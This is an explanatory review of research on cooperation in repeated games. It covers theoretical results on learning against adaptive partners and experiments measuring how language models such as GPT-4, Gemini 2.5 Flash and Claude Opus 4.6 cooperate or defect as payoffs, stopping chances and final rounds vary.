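Some algorithms choose at random between settling and exploring forever. The proof defeats them by combining the two partners, but the combined partner's strategy may be impossible for a computer to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed against every computable partner of this forgiving kind.

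The theorem is consistent with the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues and Weis and colleagues observed. It concerns a guarantee against every possible partner, including one designed to defeat a particular algorithm, while the agents in those studies met partners like those they had trained with. It also concerns only long-run averages in an endless game. In a supergame that lasts four rounds on average, a partner would have little time to outwait the other player.

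Learning becomes possible again if the partner's behavior settles down within a fixed time. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner flexible if, whatever has happened before, the average payoff from an action over some fixed number of rounds is a good estimate of its long-run payoff. With such a partner, an algorithm by de Farias and Megiddo can do as well in the long run as the best strategy on a given list. A slightly weaker condition also works, where the number of rounds needed grows slowly as the game goes on.

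Many ordinary learners fail even the weaker condition. Fictitious play, a classic rule, chooses the best reply to the other player's average behaviour so far. If the learner has played one action for 1,000 rounds, a partner using this rule needs to see about 1,000 rounds of a different action before it switches. The required trial therefore grows in proportion to the length of the game. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt only when they have a reason to, for example because a simpler strategy would earn less against the learners they expect to meet. They leave it to future work to show that this assumption makes learning possible.

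### When selfish learning loses out

The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments pursued only their own payoff, however far ahead they looked. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) tested whether a learner could earn more by pursuing a different objective.

A selfish learner tries small random changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. Fairness-mediated team learning makes the same kind of changes but judges them by both players' payoffs. It usually keeps changes that raise the combined payoff when the two payoffs are close, and gives priority to changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. It therefore needs to know the partner's payoffs, and it treats equal payoffs as fair, though a partner may disagree.

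McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs with random starting strategies in a dilemma where cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2. Only about 6 percent of selfish pairs reached mutual cooperation, but most pairs reached it when one player used the team rule.

The team learner could lead a selfish partner out of permanent defection. While both players defect, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner accepts changes that make it cooperate occasionally. It loses points at first. But some of the changes make its cooperation depend on the partner's, and once that dependence passes a threshold, the selfish partner gains by cooperating too. Naive gradient learners rarely reach this threshold by themselves.

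The team rule needs both of its goals, fairness and the combined payoff. When McAvoy and colleagues removed the fairness goal, selfish partners exploited the learner. When they removed the combined payoff goal, the players earned equal but low payoffs.

The learning rules then competed in a population where the rule that earned more became more common. With fewer than about 20 opportunities to change strategy, selfish learning won because the team rule's early losses outweighed its later gains. With more than about 60, the team rule took over even if only one learner in a thousand used it at first. Between those points, the outcome depended on which rule was more common at the start.

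Selfish learning survived in games where selfish pairs already reached the highest possible combined payoff, even if they divided it unequally. Which rule spread depended on the average payoff, and in these games the team rule could make the division fairer but couldn't raise the average.

McAvoy and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which people played a repeated dilemma without knowing that their partner was a computer. One program played an extortionate strategy and another a generous one, but against either, people earned the most by always cooperating. At first, people cooperated in about 31 percent of rounds with either program. By the end, they cooperated in 85 percent of rounds with the generous program and 33 percent with the extortionate one.

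These people didn't behave like naive learners, who would have given in to extortion. The difference between the two programs disappeared when participants knew they were playing against a computer. An agent that has learned to extort naive learners may therefore gain much less from people who think they are playing against another person.

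## Language models that predict the next move and those that plan ahead

A language model can adapt to its partner without storing anything in a table or changing its weights. In each round, a program writes the rules, the payoffs and all earlier moves into the prompt, and the model returns its next move. Whatever the model learns about its partner during a supergame comes from this growing record, and is lost if the next supergame starts with an empty one.

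Researchers call this in-context learning. The prompt doesn't include the long-run value of any move. But the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the history of play changes those probabilities. It can therefore make the model more or less likely to cooperate, much as an update to a Q-learner's table does.

The two valuations correspond to two ways of prompting. One has the model predict the partner's next move and then reply to it, which is stage-payoff valuation with a forecast added. The other has it guess the partner's whole strategy and then compares plans for the rest of the game, which is long-horizon valuation. Defecting is always the best one-round reply in the running game, so predicting the next move more accurately can't lead to cooperation. But if the model guesses that the partner plays grim trigger, planning ahead favours cooperation.

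### GPT-4 in a ten-round dilemma

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models (GPT-4, text-davinci-003, text-davinci-002, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B) play one another in games where each player had two possible moves. Every game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones have long since replaced them, so their scores are now a historical record.

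Across 1,224 games, GPT-4 scored highest, earning 0.85 of the points it would have earned if both players had always played to its advantage. Llama 2 scored lowest, with 0.70. GPT-4 did better in games of the prisoner's dilemma type (0.87) than in games where the players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones (0.80). A player can reach the maximum score in the dilemma only by exploiting its partner in every round, so a high score there does not indicate cooperation.

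Akata and colleagues most closely examined a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. GPT-4 cooperated for all ten rounds with a copy of itself and with a partner that always cooperated. But when a partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again, as in the grim trigger strategy. It behaved this way in nearly all the variants with different labels, currencies and cover stories.

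Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving and selfish, but refusing to forgive also earned the most points against this partner. The partner's moves followed a fixed script, so defecting in the last nine rounds earned 90 points, while cooperating would have earned 72. Defection was the better choice under both valuations.

GPT-4's cooperation is harder to explain. A player that judged each round separately would have defected from the start, and one that planned for the known end would have defected at least in round ten. GPT-4 defected in every round only when the prompt described a partner that would defect once and otherwise cooperate. When the prompt instead included a statement that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again after a defection. Information about the partner could therefore change GPT-4's play even though the payoffs stayed the same.

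### A correct forecast that did not guide the move

The other game Akata and colleagues examined closely was the Battle of the Sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky. When both players attend the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. People often solve this game by taking turns, so the team paired GPT-4 with a partner that alternated between the two events. As player 1, GPT-4 chose its favourite in all ten rounds and met its partner in only five. It earned 50 points, but would have earned 85 by following the alternation.

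GPT-4 could predict its partner's pattern even though it failed to follow it. When asked, it predicted the partner's next move correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 onwards when the prompt presented the game as one between two other players. Akata and colleagues then made GPT-4 predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5, which raised coordination to 80 percent and its score to 71 points. Looking one move ahead was enough because the partner followed a fixed pattern, so matching its next move was the best reply over any number of rounds.

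The benefit of predicting first depended on GPT-4's role and its partner. When GPT-4 was player 2, predicting first lowered its coordination with the alternating partner from 50 to 30 percent. When a GPT-4 that predicted first played against one that did not, it went along with its partner's preferred option in nine rounds out of ten and earned 63 points to the partner's 90. Stastny and colleagues' flexible agents had the same weakness against stubborn partners.

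Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds of each game against GPT-4 without telling them whether their partner was human. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often and scored higher against the version that predicted their move before choosing its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, and people's scores did not measurably change. GPT-4 was evidently not choosing the best one-round reply to its predictions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since that reply is always to defect.

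### When forecasts of a partner come true

Akata and colleagues observed particular models over ten rounds. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks what a model that predicts its partner's move and responds to it would eventually do in an endless game. His proof extends earlier work on Bayesian players. A Bayesian player starts with a probability for each strategy its partner might be using. After every round, it raises the probability of the strategies that predicted the partner's move well and lowers the others.

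In the founding result, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) showed that players who update in this way and choose the best reply to their beliefs eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The result requires a "grain of truth", meaning that no player gives zero probability to anything that can happen under the strategies actually in use. Each player's forecasts of future moves then become accurate, and players who make best replies to accurate forecasts are in equilibrium.

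Kang argues that a player can forecast a partner who is also learning. If the partner's initial beliefs, updating method and decision rule are fixed, the partner follows a single strategy throughout. That strategy assigns a move to every history, so the partner's apparent changes are reactions to what has happened. The environment is then stationary, but the player's list of possible strategies must include one as complicated as a learning partner's.

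By Kang's account, John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that players often can't both keep a grain of truth in their beliefs and make perfect replies after every possible history, because those replies fall outside the set of strategies the players can learn to predict.

Suppose each player in the running game believes that the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability 2/3 and always cooperates with probability 1/3. Steady cooperation is worth 160. A better plan is to defect in the first round as a test, then cooperate in the second while watching the partner's response. If the partner retaliates, it must be playing tit-for-tat, and the player keeps cooperating, for a total of 149. If the partner doesn't retaliate, the player defects from then on, for a total of 192.5. The plan is worth 163.5 on average. But if both players follow it, both defect in the first round, which each had considered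 impossible. Adding the plan to the strategies they consider possible would change their beliefs and therefore the best plan.

According to *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024), Foster and Young found games in which Bayesian players don't converge to a Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that such results limited the use of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The paper restores the grain of truth by giving all players access to the same reflective oracle. This oracle is a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and no real agent has one.

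Kang instead follows Thomas Norman (2022), who required accurate forecasts and near-best replies only along the path that play actually takes. Players then don't need to be right about histories that never occur. Norman found that even this weaker requirement can't be met in a class of games called MM*. Two quantities define the class for each player:

- the payoff from openly committing to the best single move, when the others then reply in their own interest (if they have several equally good replies, they choose the one worst for the player)
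- the payoff that hostile opponents could hold the player down to.

A game is MM* if, for every player, the payoff they can guarantee by committing to a move is smaller than the lowest average payoff hostile opponents can force on them. Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, is MM* because a player who commits to a move always loses, but hostile opponents can't push a player's average below 0. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it. In the running game, both payoffs are 25, so the theorem can apply.

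### Sampling one strategy and planning against it

Kalai and Lehrer's players calculate the best reply to all their beliefs taken together. Kang argues that language models don't do this, citing experiments in which the models' choices did not fit the probabilities they had stated. He models them as picking one strategy the partner might be using, at random and in proportion to its current probability, and then choosing the best plan against it for the rest of the game. He calls this posterior-sampling best response.

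Suppose an agent in the running game has seen several rounds of mutual cooperation and gives probability 0.8 to grim trigger and 0.2 to always cooperate. If it draws grim trigger, it plans to keep cooperating, which is worth 160 against either strategy. If it draws always cooperate, it plans to defect in every round, which is worth 200 if that guess is right and 125 if it is wrong, or 140 on average. An exact Bayesian would therefore cooperate, but the sampling agent defects one time in five and so loses 4 points on average. Kang proves that, when payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the loss from sampling never exceeds the chance that two independent draws differ. Here that chance is 0.32 and the loss is about 0.03.

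The loss disappears if the agent becomes certain enough about its partner, but more mutual cooperation can't make it more certain here. The partner would cooperate under either strategy, so the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that drew a new strategy every round would defect by the fifth round on average, and if the partner played grim trigger, cooperation would end for good.

Kang's assumptions rule out this situation. His theorem says that, with probability 1, there comes a point after which play stays as close as one likes to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. For sampling agents, it requires that:

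- the game is not MM*
- each agent's list of partner strategies is finite and includes the partner's true strategy
- experience eventually concentrates the agent's belief on the true strategy, or on others that would give the agent the same payoff from any plan it might follow
- the agent carries out the plan it has selected.

The third requirement is very hard to meet in a cooperative game, because strategies that punish differently look identical as long as nobody defects. Kang meets it in his applications by leaving such strategies off the list. The second is also hard to meet, because the verified lists contain simple deterministic rules, while the partner is itself an agent that samples and plans. The assumption holds only if the partner's behaviour matches one of those rules.

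The theorem doesn't predict cooperation, since two agents that always defect also satisfy its conclusion. It guarantees Nash equilibrium but not subgame perfection, and it sets no limit on how long convergence takes, whereas supergames in the running game are usually short. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* cautions that even when learners' moves converge to equilibrium, a player might still gain by switching to a different learning algorithm.

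Kang proves a separate result for agents that predict only the next move and choose the best one-round reply. If every player is such an agent and their beliefs contain a grain of truth, they eventually play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round. Because none of them randomizes, accurate forecasts eventually identify the next move exactly, and each player then makes a best reply to what the others actually do. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) had already stated a similar conclusion for rational learners who care only about the current round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this equilibrium is mutual defection, and these agents reach it in the first round, before learning anything.

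### Five games with Qwen 3.5

Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from 2026. Two fresh copies played each other using the same decision rule, with 20 supergames for each game and rule. He compared three rules:

- Direct choice: the model names its next move at once, with its usual reasoning switched off.
- Predict, then act: the model first predicts the partner's next move, as in Akata and colleagues' method.
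- Sample and plan: the model picks a label for the partner's strategy from a list. A simulation then plays several candidate strategies against that label, and the agent follows the one with the highest value.

The games were a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −5, the Battle of the Sexes, and three games based on markets and aid. In Promo, two sellers earn the most by taking turns offering discounts. In Samaritan, a helper wants the recipient to work, but the recipient would rather rely on the help. In Lemons, a seller can cheat a buyer by delivering low-quality goods.

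The first test measured how often the players' moves in rounds 190 to 200 fitted any equilibrium, whether of the stage game or of a chosen cooperative arrangement. Prediction and planning both scored 100 percent in all five games, and direct choice did so in every game except Lemons, where it scored 0. The test is a weak measure of cooperation because it counts both mutual defection and mutual cooperation as successes in the dilemma.

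In the second, stricter test, the prompt described one cooperative arrangement and told the model to expect the partner to follow it. In the dilemma, the players were to cooperate, punish a defection for three rounds, and then cooperate again. Kang then repeated the test without giving the agents the payoffs, so they had to infer them from noisy private results. The table gives the percentage of rounds 190 to 200 that followed the arrangement, first with known payoffs and then with unknown ones.

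| Game | Direct choice | Predict, then act | Sample and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 15.0 | 99.5 / 72.7 |
| Promo | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 3.6 | 100.0 / 75.9 |
| Samaritan | 0.0 / 5.0 | 0.0 / 4.5 | 99.5 / 79.1 |
| Lemons | 0.0 / 10.0 | 0.0 / 5.0 | 100.0 / 75.0 |

With known payoffs, the agents that planned ahead achieved mutual cooperation in all but one of the 220 scored rounds of the dilemma. The other two rules never did in those rounds, even though the prompt had told the model to expect a cooperative partner. The one-step theorem implies this result for the rule that predicts first.

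The comparison supports the distinction between the two valuations, but it is weaker evidence about what language models do unaided. The simulation supplied the long-horizon calculation, and the model's main task was to choose a label that the prompt had already made likely. Kang describes this as a test of carrying out a cooperative plan once favourable beliefs are in place. He did not test Qwen with its ordinary reasoning left on and no added procedure, a version that might have planned ahead by itself or defected. Both players always used the same model and rule, so the results don't show how a planning agent would fare against a different kind of partner.

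### What 200 guaranteed rounds do to the test

Kang's supergames were also much less uncertain than the running game, because the first 200 rounds were guaranteed. The 0.75 chance of another round applied only from the end of round 200, and all the scored rounds were among the guaranteed ones.

In round 190, an agent could count on ten more rounds and expect another three after those, whereas a player in the running game can never expect more than three. The agent therefore stood to lose more by defecting. Under the cooperative rule in Kang's dilemma, a defector gains 2 points and then loses at least 3 in each of the next three rounds. In round 190 those three rounds were certain, so the loss was at least 9 points. If the game could have ended after any round, the expected loss would have been at least about 5.2 points.

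Cooperation is worthwhile in both cases, so an agent that ignored the stopping chance and assumed the game would never end could have produced the same scores. Of the eleven scored rounds, only round 200 required a choice without knowing whether another round would follow. The random end still ruled out backward induction. Kang included matching games with a known final round to test whether that mattered, but his main results give figures only for the games with a random end.

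## Whether language models respond to the chance of another round

Kang's test does not show whether a language model takes into account the chance that a game will end. A more direct test varies only that chance. A model that uses a long-horizon valuation should cooperate less as the chance of stopping rises, while a model that considers each round separately should not change its behavior.

In theory, cooperation should not decline steadily as the stopping chance rises. Several studies use the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, for which grim trigger can sustain mutual cooperation when δ, the chance of another round, is above 0.5. Raising the stopping chance from 10 to 25 percent lowers δ from 0.9 to 0.75. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, and the basin of attraction of always defect grows only from 0.06 to 0.20, so a player who is fairly confident that its partner will reciprocate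 should cooperate in both cases. At a stopping chance of 75 percent, δ is 0.25 and steady mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, so a player who looks ahead should defect.

### Stopping chances of 10, 25 and 75 percent

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, ran seven tournaments with these payoffs and stopping chances. In six of them, two language models competed against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next, replacing copies of lower-scoring strategies.

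In every round, the model received a prompt with the payoffs, the stopping chance and up to 20 earlier moves. Its instructions were to maximise its total score and to give its reasoning before its move. Matches lasted at most 30 rounds, but even at a 10 percent stopping chance, fewer than one in twenty would last that long. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions, each with a written explanation.

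The older pair of models was GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer pair was GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One tournament kept adding a player that moved at random. In the last tournament, the newer pair and Claude 3 Haiku played only against each other, a random player and a program that inferred its partner's strategy. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves.

| Tournament | Gemini | OpenAI | Claude |
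|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% stopping chance | 63.1 | 80.9 | – |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3 | 80.2 | – |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2 | 87.6 | – |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8 | 87.1 | – |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2 | 95.7 | – |
| Newer models, 10%, random player added | 84.4 | 87.3 | – |
| Three language models, 10% | 92.5 | 95.7 | 95.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as a far-sighted player should in theory. It cooperated a little less when the game had a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, and almost never when the chance was 75 percent. GPT-4o mini did not follow this pattern and cooperated most when the game was most likely to end. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so it is unclear how much the smaller differences would vary from run to run, but Gemini's drop in cooperation from 77 to 2 percent is too large to dismiss for that reason.

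GPT-4o mini's rise to 95.7 percent cooperation may partly reflect shorter matches rather than a change in strategy. At a stopping chance of 75 percent, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, compared with about a tenth at 10 percent. A player that opens with cooperation and punishes defection will therefore cooperate more often in very short matches, because it has fewer defections to punish. GPT-4o mini made only 194 decisions in that tournament before it died out. When a partner exploited it and the match continued, it retaliated in five cases out of six.

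The same effect can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation collapsed. With a 25 percent chance of stopping, the model rarely cooperated again once either player had defected, so it must have usually opened with cooperation to reach an overall cooperation rate of 77 percent. With a 75 percent chance, it almost always opened with defection. The model had no information about its partner's play before the opening move, so the stopping chance in the prompt probably caused this change.

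After a round of mutual cooperation, both newer models cooperated at least 98 percent of the time, whether the chance of stopping was 10 or 25 percent. A player that compares continuation values would do this, since cooperation is worth more than defection in both cases, but so would a player that just copies its partner's last move.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the move

The explanations might show which of these the models were doing. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models code a random tenth of the explanations for explicit or implied mentions of the time horizon. The table shows how often the horizon came up in those on which both coders agreed, with the number of explanations in brackets.

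| Stopping chance | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.6% (1,077) | 58.3% (652) |
| 25% | 55.0% (218) | 42.6% (129) |
| 75% | 98.6% (148) | 30.0% (10) |
| 10%, random player added | 90.6% (235) | 67.0% (179) |

The paper also gives overall rates of about 94 percent for Gemini and 76 percent for OpenAI's models, but the figures in the table average 70 and 58 percent, so the overall rates are uncertain. The contrast at 75 percent is clearer for Gemini than for GPT-4o mini, which had only ten explanations.

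A model can also mention the horizon without responding to it. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75 percent chance that the game would end but cooperated to build trust for later rounds. Claude 3 Haiku mentioned the horizon in every coded explanation, but in one it called a 10 percent stopping chance high and defected for the immediate payoff.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasoning nevertheless produces the decision. A model writes its explanation before its move, as part of the same text, so the explanation can influence the move. They add that the models' moves vary with their explanations. At a 25 percent stopping chance, Gemini cooperated in 62.5 percent of the cases where it mentioned the horizon and 81.6 percent of the rest. After a partner's defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76 percent of the time when they discussed the partner's likely behaviour in their explanation,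 and never when they did not.

The most telling example is a mistake Gemini made in the 75 percent tournament. It calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, when the true figure is 1.33, then argued for building cooperation and cooperated. This was the only coded case in that tournament where Gemini cooperated after mentioning the horizon. An average of four rounds would have justified cooperating.

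This suggests that the explanation may influence the move, but the history of play could instead shape both. A model already likely to cooperate might also produce a calculation that supports cooperating. Payne and Alloui-Cros relied on correlations and examples, and did not test whether altering an explanation changed the move.

### Repetition matters, but its expected length may not

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repeated games with one-round games using more recent models. They used four games:

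- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and gain by slightly undercutting the other
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return
- a public goods game for three players.

The models played each game in its one-round form and with several added mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players kept meeting, with δ = 0.8, and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see the new partner's recent moves, and a fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them according to a published plan. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on their moves. Every model was instructed to maximise its own points.

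The table gives each model's average payoff across the four games, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. A model can score above 1 by exploiting others and below 0 by being exploited.

| Mechanism | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
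| None | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's moves only | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

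In the one-round games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The models behaved very differently when the games were repeated, and the average payoff rose from 0.07 to 0.59. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-earning models became more common, the average payoff under repetition reached 0.99.

Tewolde and colleagues then tried continuation probabilities (δ) of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models' behaviour did not respond to δ. They cite a study by Pal and co-authors from the same year that found the same result. People generally cooperate more as δ rises.

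That insensitivity is weaker evidence against planning than it seems. Grim trigger supports cooperation in this game whenever δ is above 0.5, and all three tested values are above that threshold. The basin of attraction of always defect shrinks from 0.43 at δ = 0.7 to 0.11 at δ = 0.9, but a planning model that assigned, say, a 60 percent chance to its partner playing grim trigger would still cooperate at all three values. A test that also included δ = 0.3 would have been much more informative because that value is below the threshold.

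The reputation results are harder to reconcile with theory. Reputation mechanisms were more effective when the continuation probability was lower, even though a player who is less likely to play again has less reason to protect its reputation. Showing the models fewer past rounds also helped. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly, but they do not explain the effect of the continuation probability.

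The changing share of first rounds may be one reason, and it would also explain part of GPT-4o mini's result. First rounds make up about 30 percent of play at δ = 0.7 and 10 percent at δ = 0.9. Under reputation, models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. Shorter games would then have a larger share of the most cooperative rounds, even if no model responded to δ. Comparing cooperation in the same round at each δ would show whether this is the reason.

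### Cooperation in a known last round

A known last round provides another test because no payoffs follow it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. The prompts stated the number of rounds, so the study doesn't test how models respond to a random end.

The models were fairly similar in competitive and coordination games. Their rates of successful coordination ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and their scores on a competitiveness index ranged from 0.28 to 0.38. They differed much more in the cooperation games, which included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates in these games ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

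Opus 4.6 and the other eight frontier models faced only scripted strategies and played each game against each strategy once. GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models, with five trials per pairing. Their different partners could therefore explain part of the difference in overall cooperation between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano. But Opus 4.6 cooperated in at least 99 percent of first rounds and GPT-5 Nano in less than 3 percent, before either could have learned anything about its partner.

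Play in the tenth round shows three patterns:

- Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 59 percent of the time.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time in every round up to the ninth, then never in the tenth.
- GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperates until the last round and then defects. Affonso calls the model a strategic exploiter, but this is also the best plan against a scripted grim-trigger partner. The pattern shows that the model responds to the end of a game, but not that it compares the values of different plans, because it could be following the standard textbook advice to defect in the last round.

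The Claude models' cooperation in the last round can't depend on future payoffs. Affonso suggests that training led these models to value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. The fall in their cooperation from 99 to 57 percent isn't clear evidence of an endgame effect. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5 percent after a partner defected, so its cooperation would fall over ten rounds as some of the scripted partners defected, even without an endgame effect.

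Cooperation also changed greatly between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o mini to 6.3 percent in GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but by the paper's own figures defection would roughly double, from about 50 to 94 percent. That increase still supports a milder version of the warning, and little can be inferred about GPT-4o mini's successors from findings about it.

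### When nobody mentions the end

A game's horizon can affect a model's play only if the model knows something about it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study after finding that its analysis assumed the players had information they lacked. In that study, seven models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, played 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and could exchange promises.

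The first version described games of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, with a known upper limit. Steady cooperation in such a game appeared to depart from the equilibrium that backward induction predicts. In fact, every game lasted exactly 15 rounds, but the prompt gave the models only the current round number, with no indication of which round would be the last.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore withdrew the comparison with backward induction. With these payoffs, a player who thinks another round is more likely than not does better by cooperating with a grim-trigger partner. High cooperation in round 15 is consistent with far-sighted play, since that round looked like any other to the models.

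The audit also removed an apparent decline in cooperation that could easily have been mistaken for an endgame effect. Replies were limited to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), and Kimi K2 often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The software recorded each empty answer as a defection, which affected 78 percent of Kimi K2's moves. With these included, cooperation appeared to fall to 76 percent. Among valid answers, it stayed between 89 and 95 percent through round 15.

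### Planning, imitation, niceness and wording

A language model could cooperate in these experiments for at least four reasons. It might plan ahead, imitate strategies from its training texts, have acquired a general tendency to be nice, or react to the wording of the prompt. The evidence suggests that no single reason explains cooperation in all models.

The evidence for planning is strongest in the Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating when the chance of the game ending became too high for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round. Both models could also have done this by remembering that cooperation needs a long future. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory helped little in their tournaments, because the literature contains no contests between these models and the length of each match was random. But a model can apply a familiar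 rule such as tit-for-tat without remembering an identical tournament.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, found signs that language models borrow strategies from game theory. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds, which GPT-4o then turned into programs. The neutral and cooperative strategies mostly opened with cooperation and then broadly followed tit-for-tat. The models still wrote game-theoretic strategies when prompts disguised the game, for instance as a negotiation over trade rules, and avoided game theory terms.

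A model that borrows a strategy can still respond to what happens in a game. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, opponents changed strategy partway through, and the top-performing model adjusted in 3.7 rounds on average, compared with 5.4 for people. The study had only ten human participants, and the paper contradicts this result by also stating that language models adapted less well than people. Some games were known to last 50 rounds and others had a 5 percent chance of stopping, but the results don't compare the two. Quick adjustment to a partner is therefore weak evidence of how a model values later rounds.

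Niceness is the most natural explanation for the Claude models' cooperation in a known last round. It doesn't fit most of the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which defected in one-round games and did much better when the games were repeated. Both studies' results could hold if models that tend to cooperate stop doing so when the prompt sets a selfish goal. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, while the sample prompt that Affonso prints gives only the rules, payoffs, length and history.

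The effect of a prompt's wording is hard to separate from other explanations for a model's cooperation. When Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o for neutral strategies, the strategies it wrote cooperated with each other in 99 percent of moves, compared with only 30 percent when they asked for aggressive ones.

Less obvious changes in wording can matter too. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described a bluffing game in three ways that they intended to be equivalent. GPT-4o mini bluffed in 8 percent of the relevant cases with the original description and in about 66 percent with the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in 58 to 59 percent with all three. The descriptions also differed in how they displayed the permitted moves, so the cause is uncertain, and results from a bluffing game may not carry over to a prisoner's dilemma. Still, a study that uses a single prompt can't show how much of a model's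 cooperation depends on that prompt.

### An experiment that would separate them

Affonso's experiment with a known last round comes closest to isolating niceness, because it rules out future rounds but keeps the partner and the earlier moves. None of these experiments separates planning from imitation. To separate them, researchers would need to vary both the payoffs and the chance that the game ends, because the point at which a planner stops cooperating depends on both.

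The running game can provide such a test. Like the people in the experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, the model could be told, in its prompt, that its partner is a program playing grim trigger. It would then choose a move after one round of mutual cooperation, with the reward R set at 40 or 32. Fixing the history would remove the problem of opening rounds. Each cell gives the value of cooperating throughout, followed by the value of defecting from now on.

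| | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 40 | 57.1 / 60.7 | 100 / 87.5 | 400 / 275 |
| R = 32 | 45.7 / 60.7 | 80 / 87.5 | 320 / 275 |

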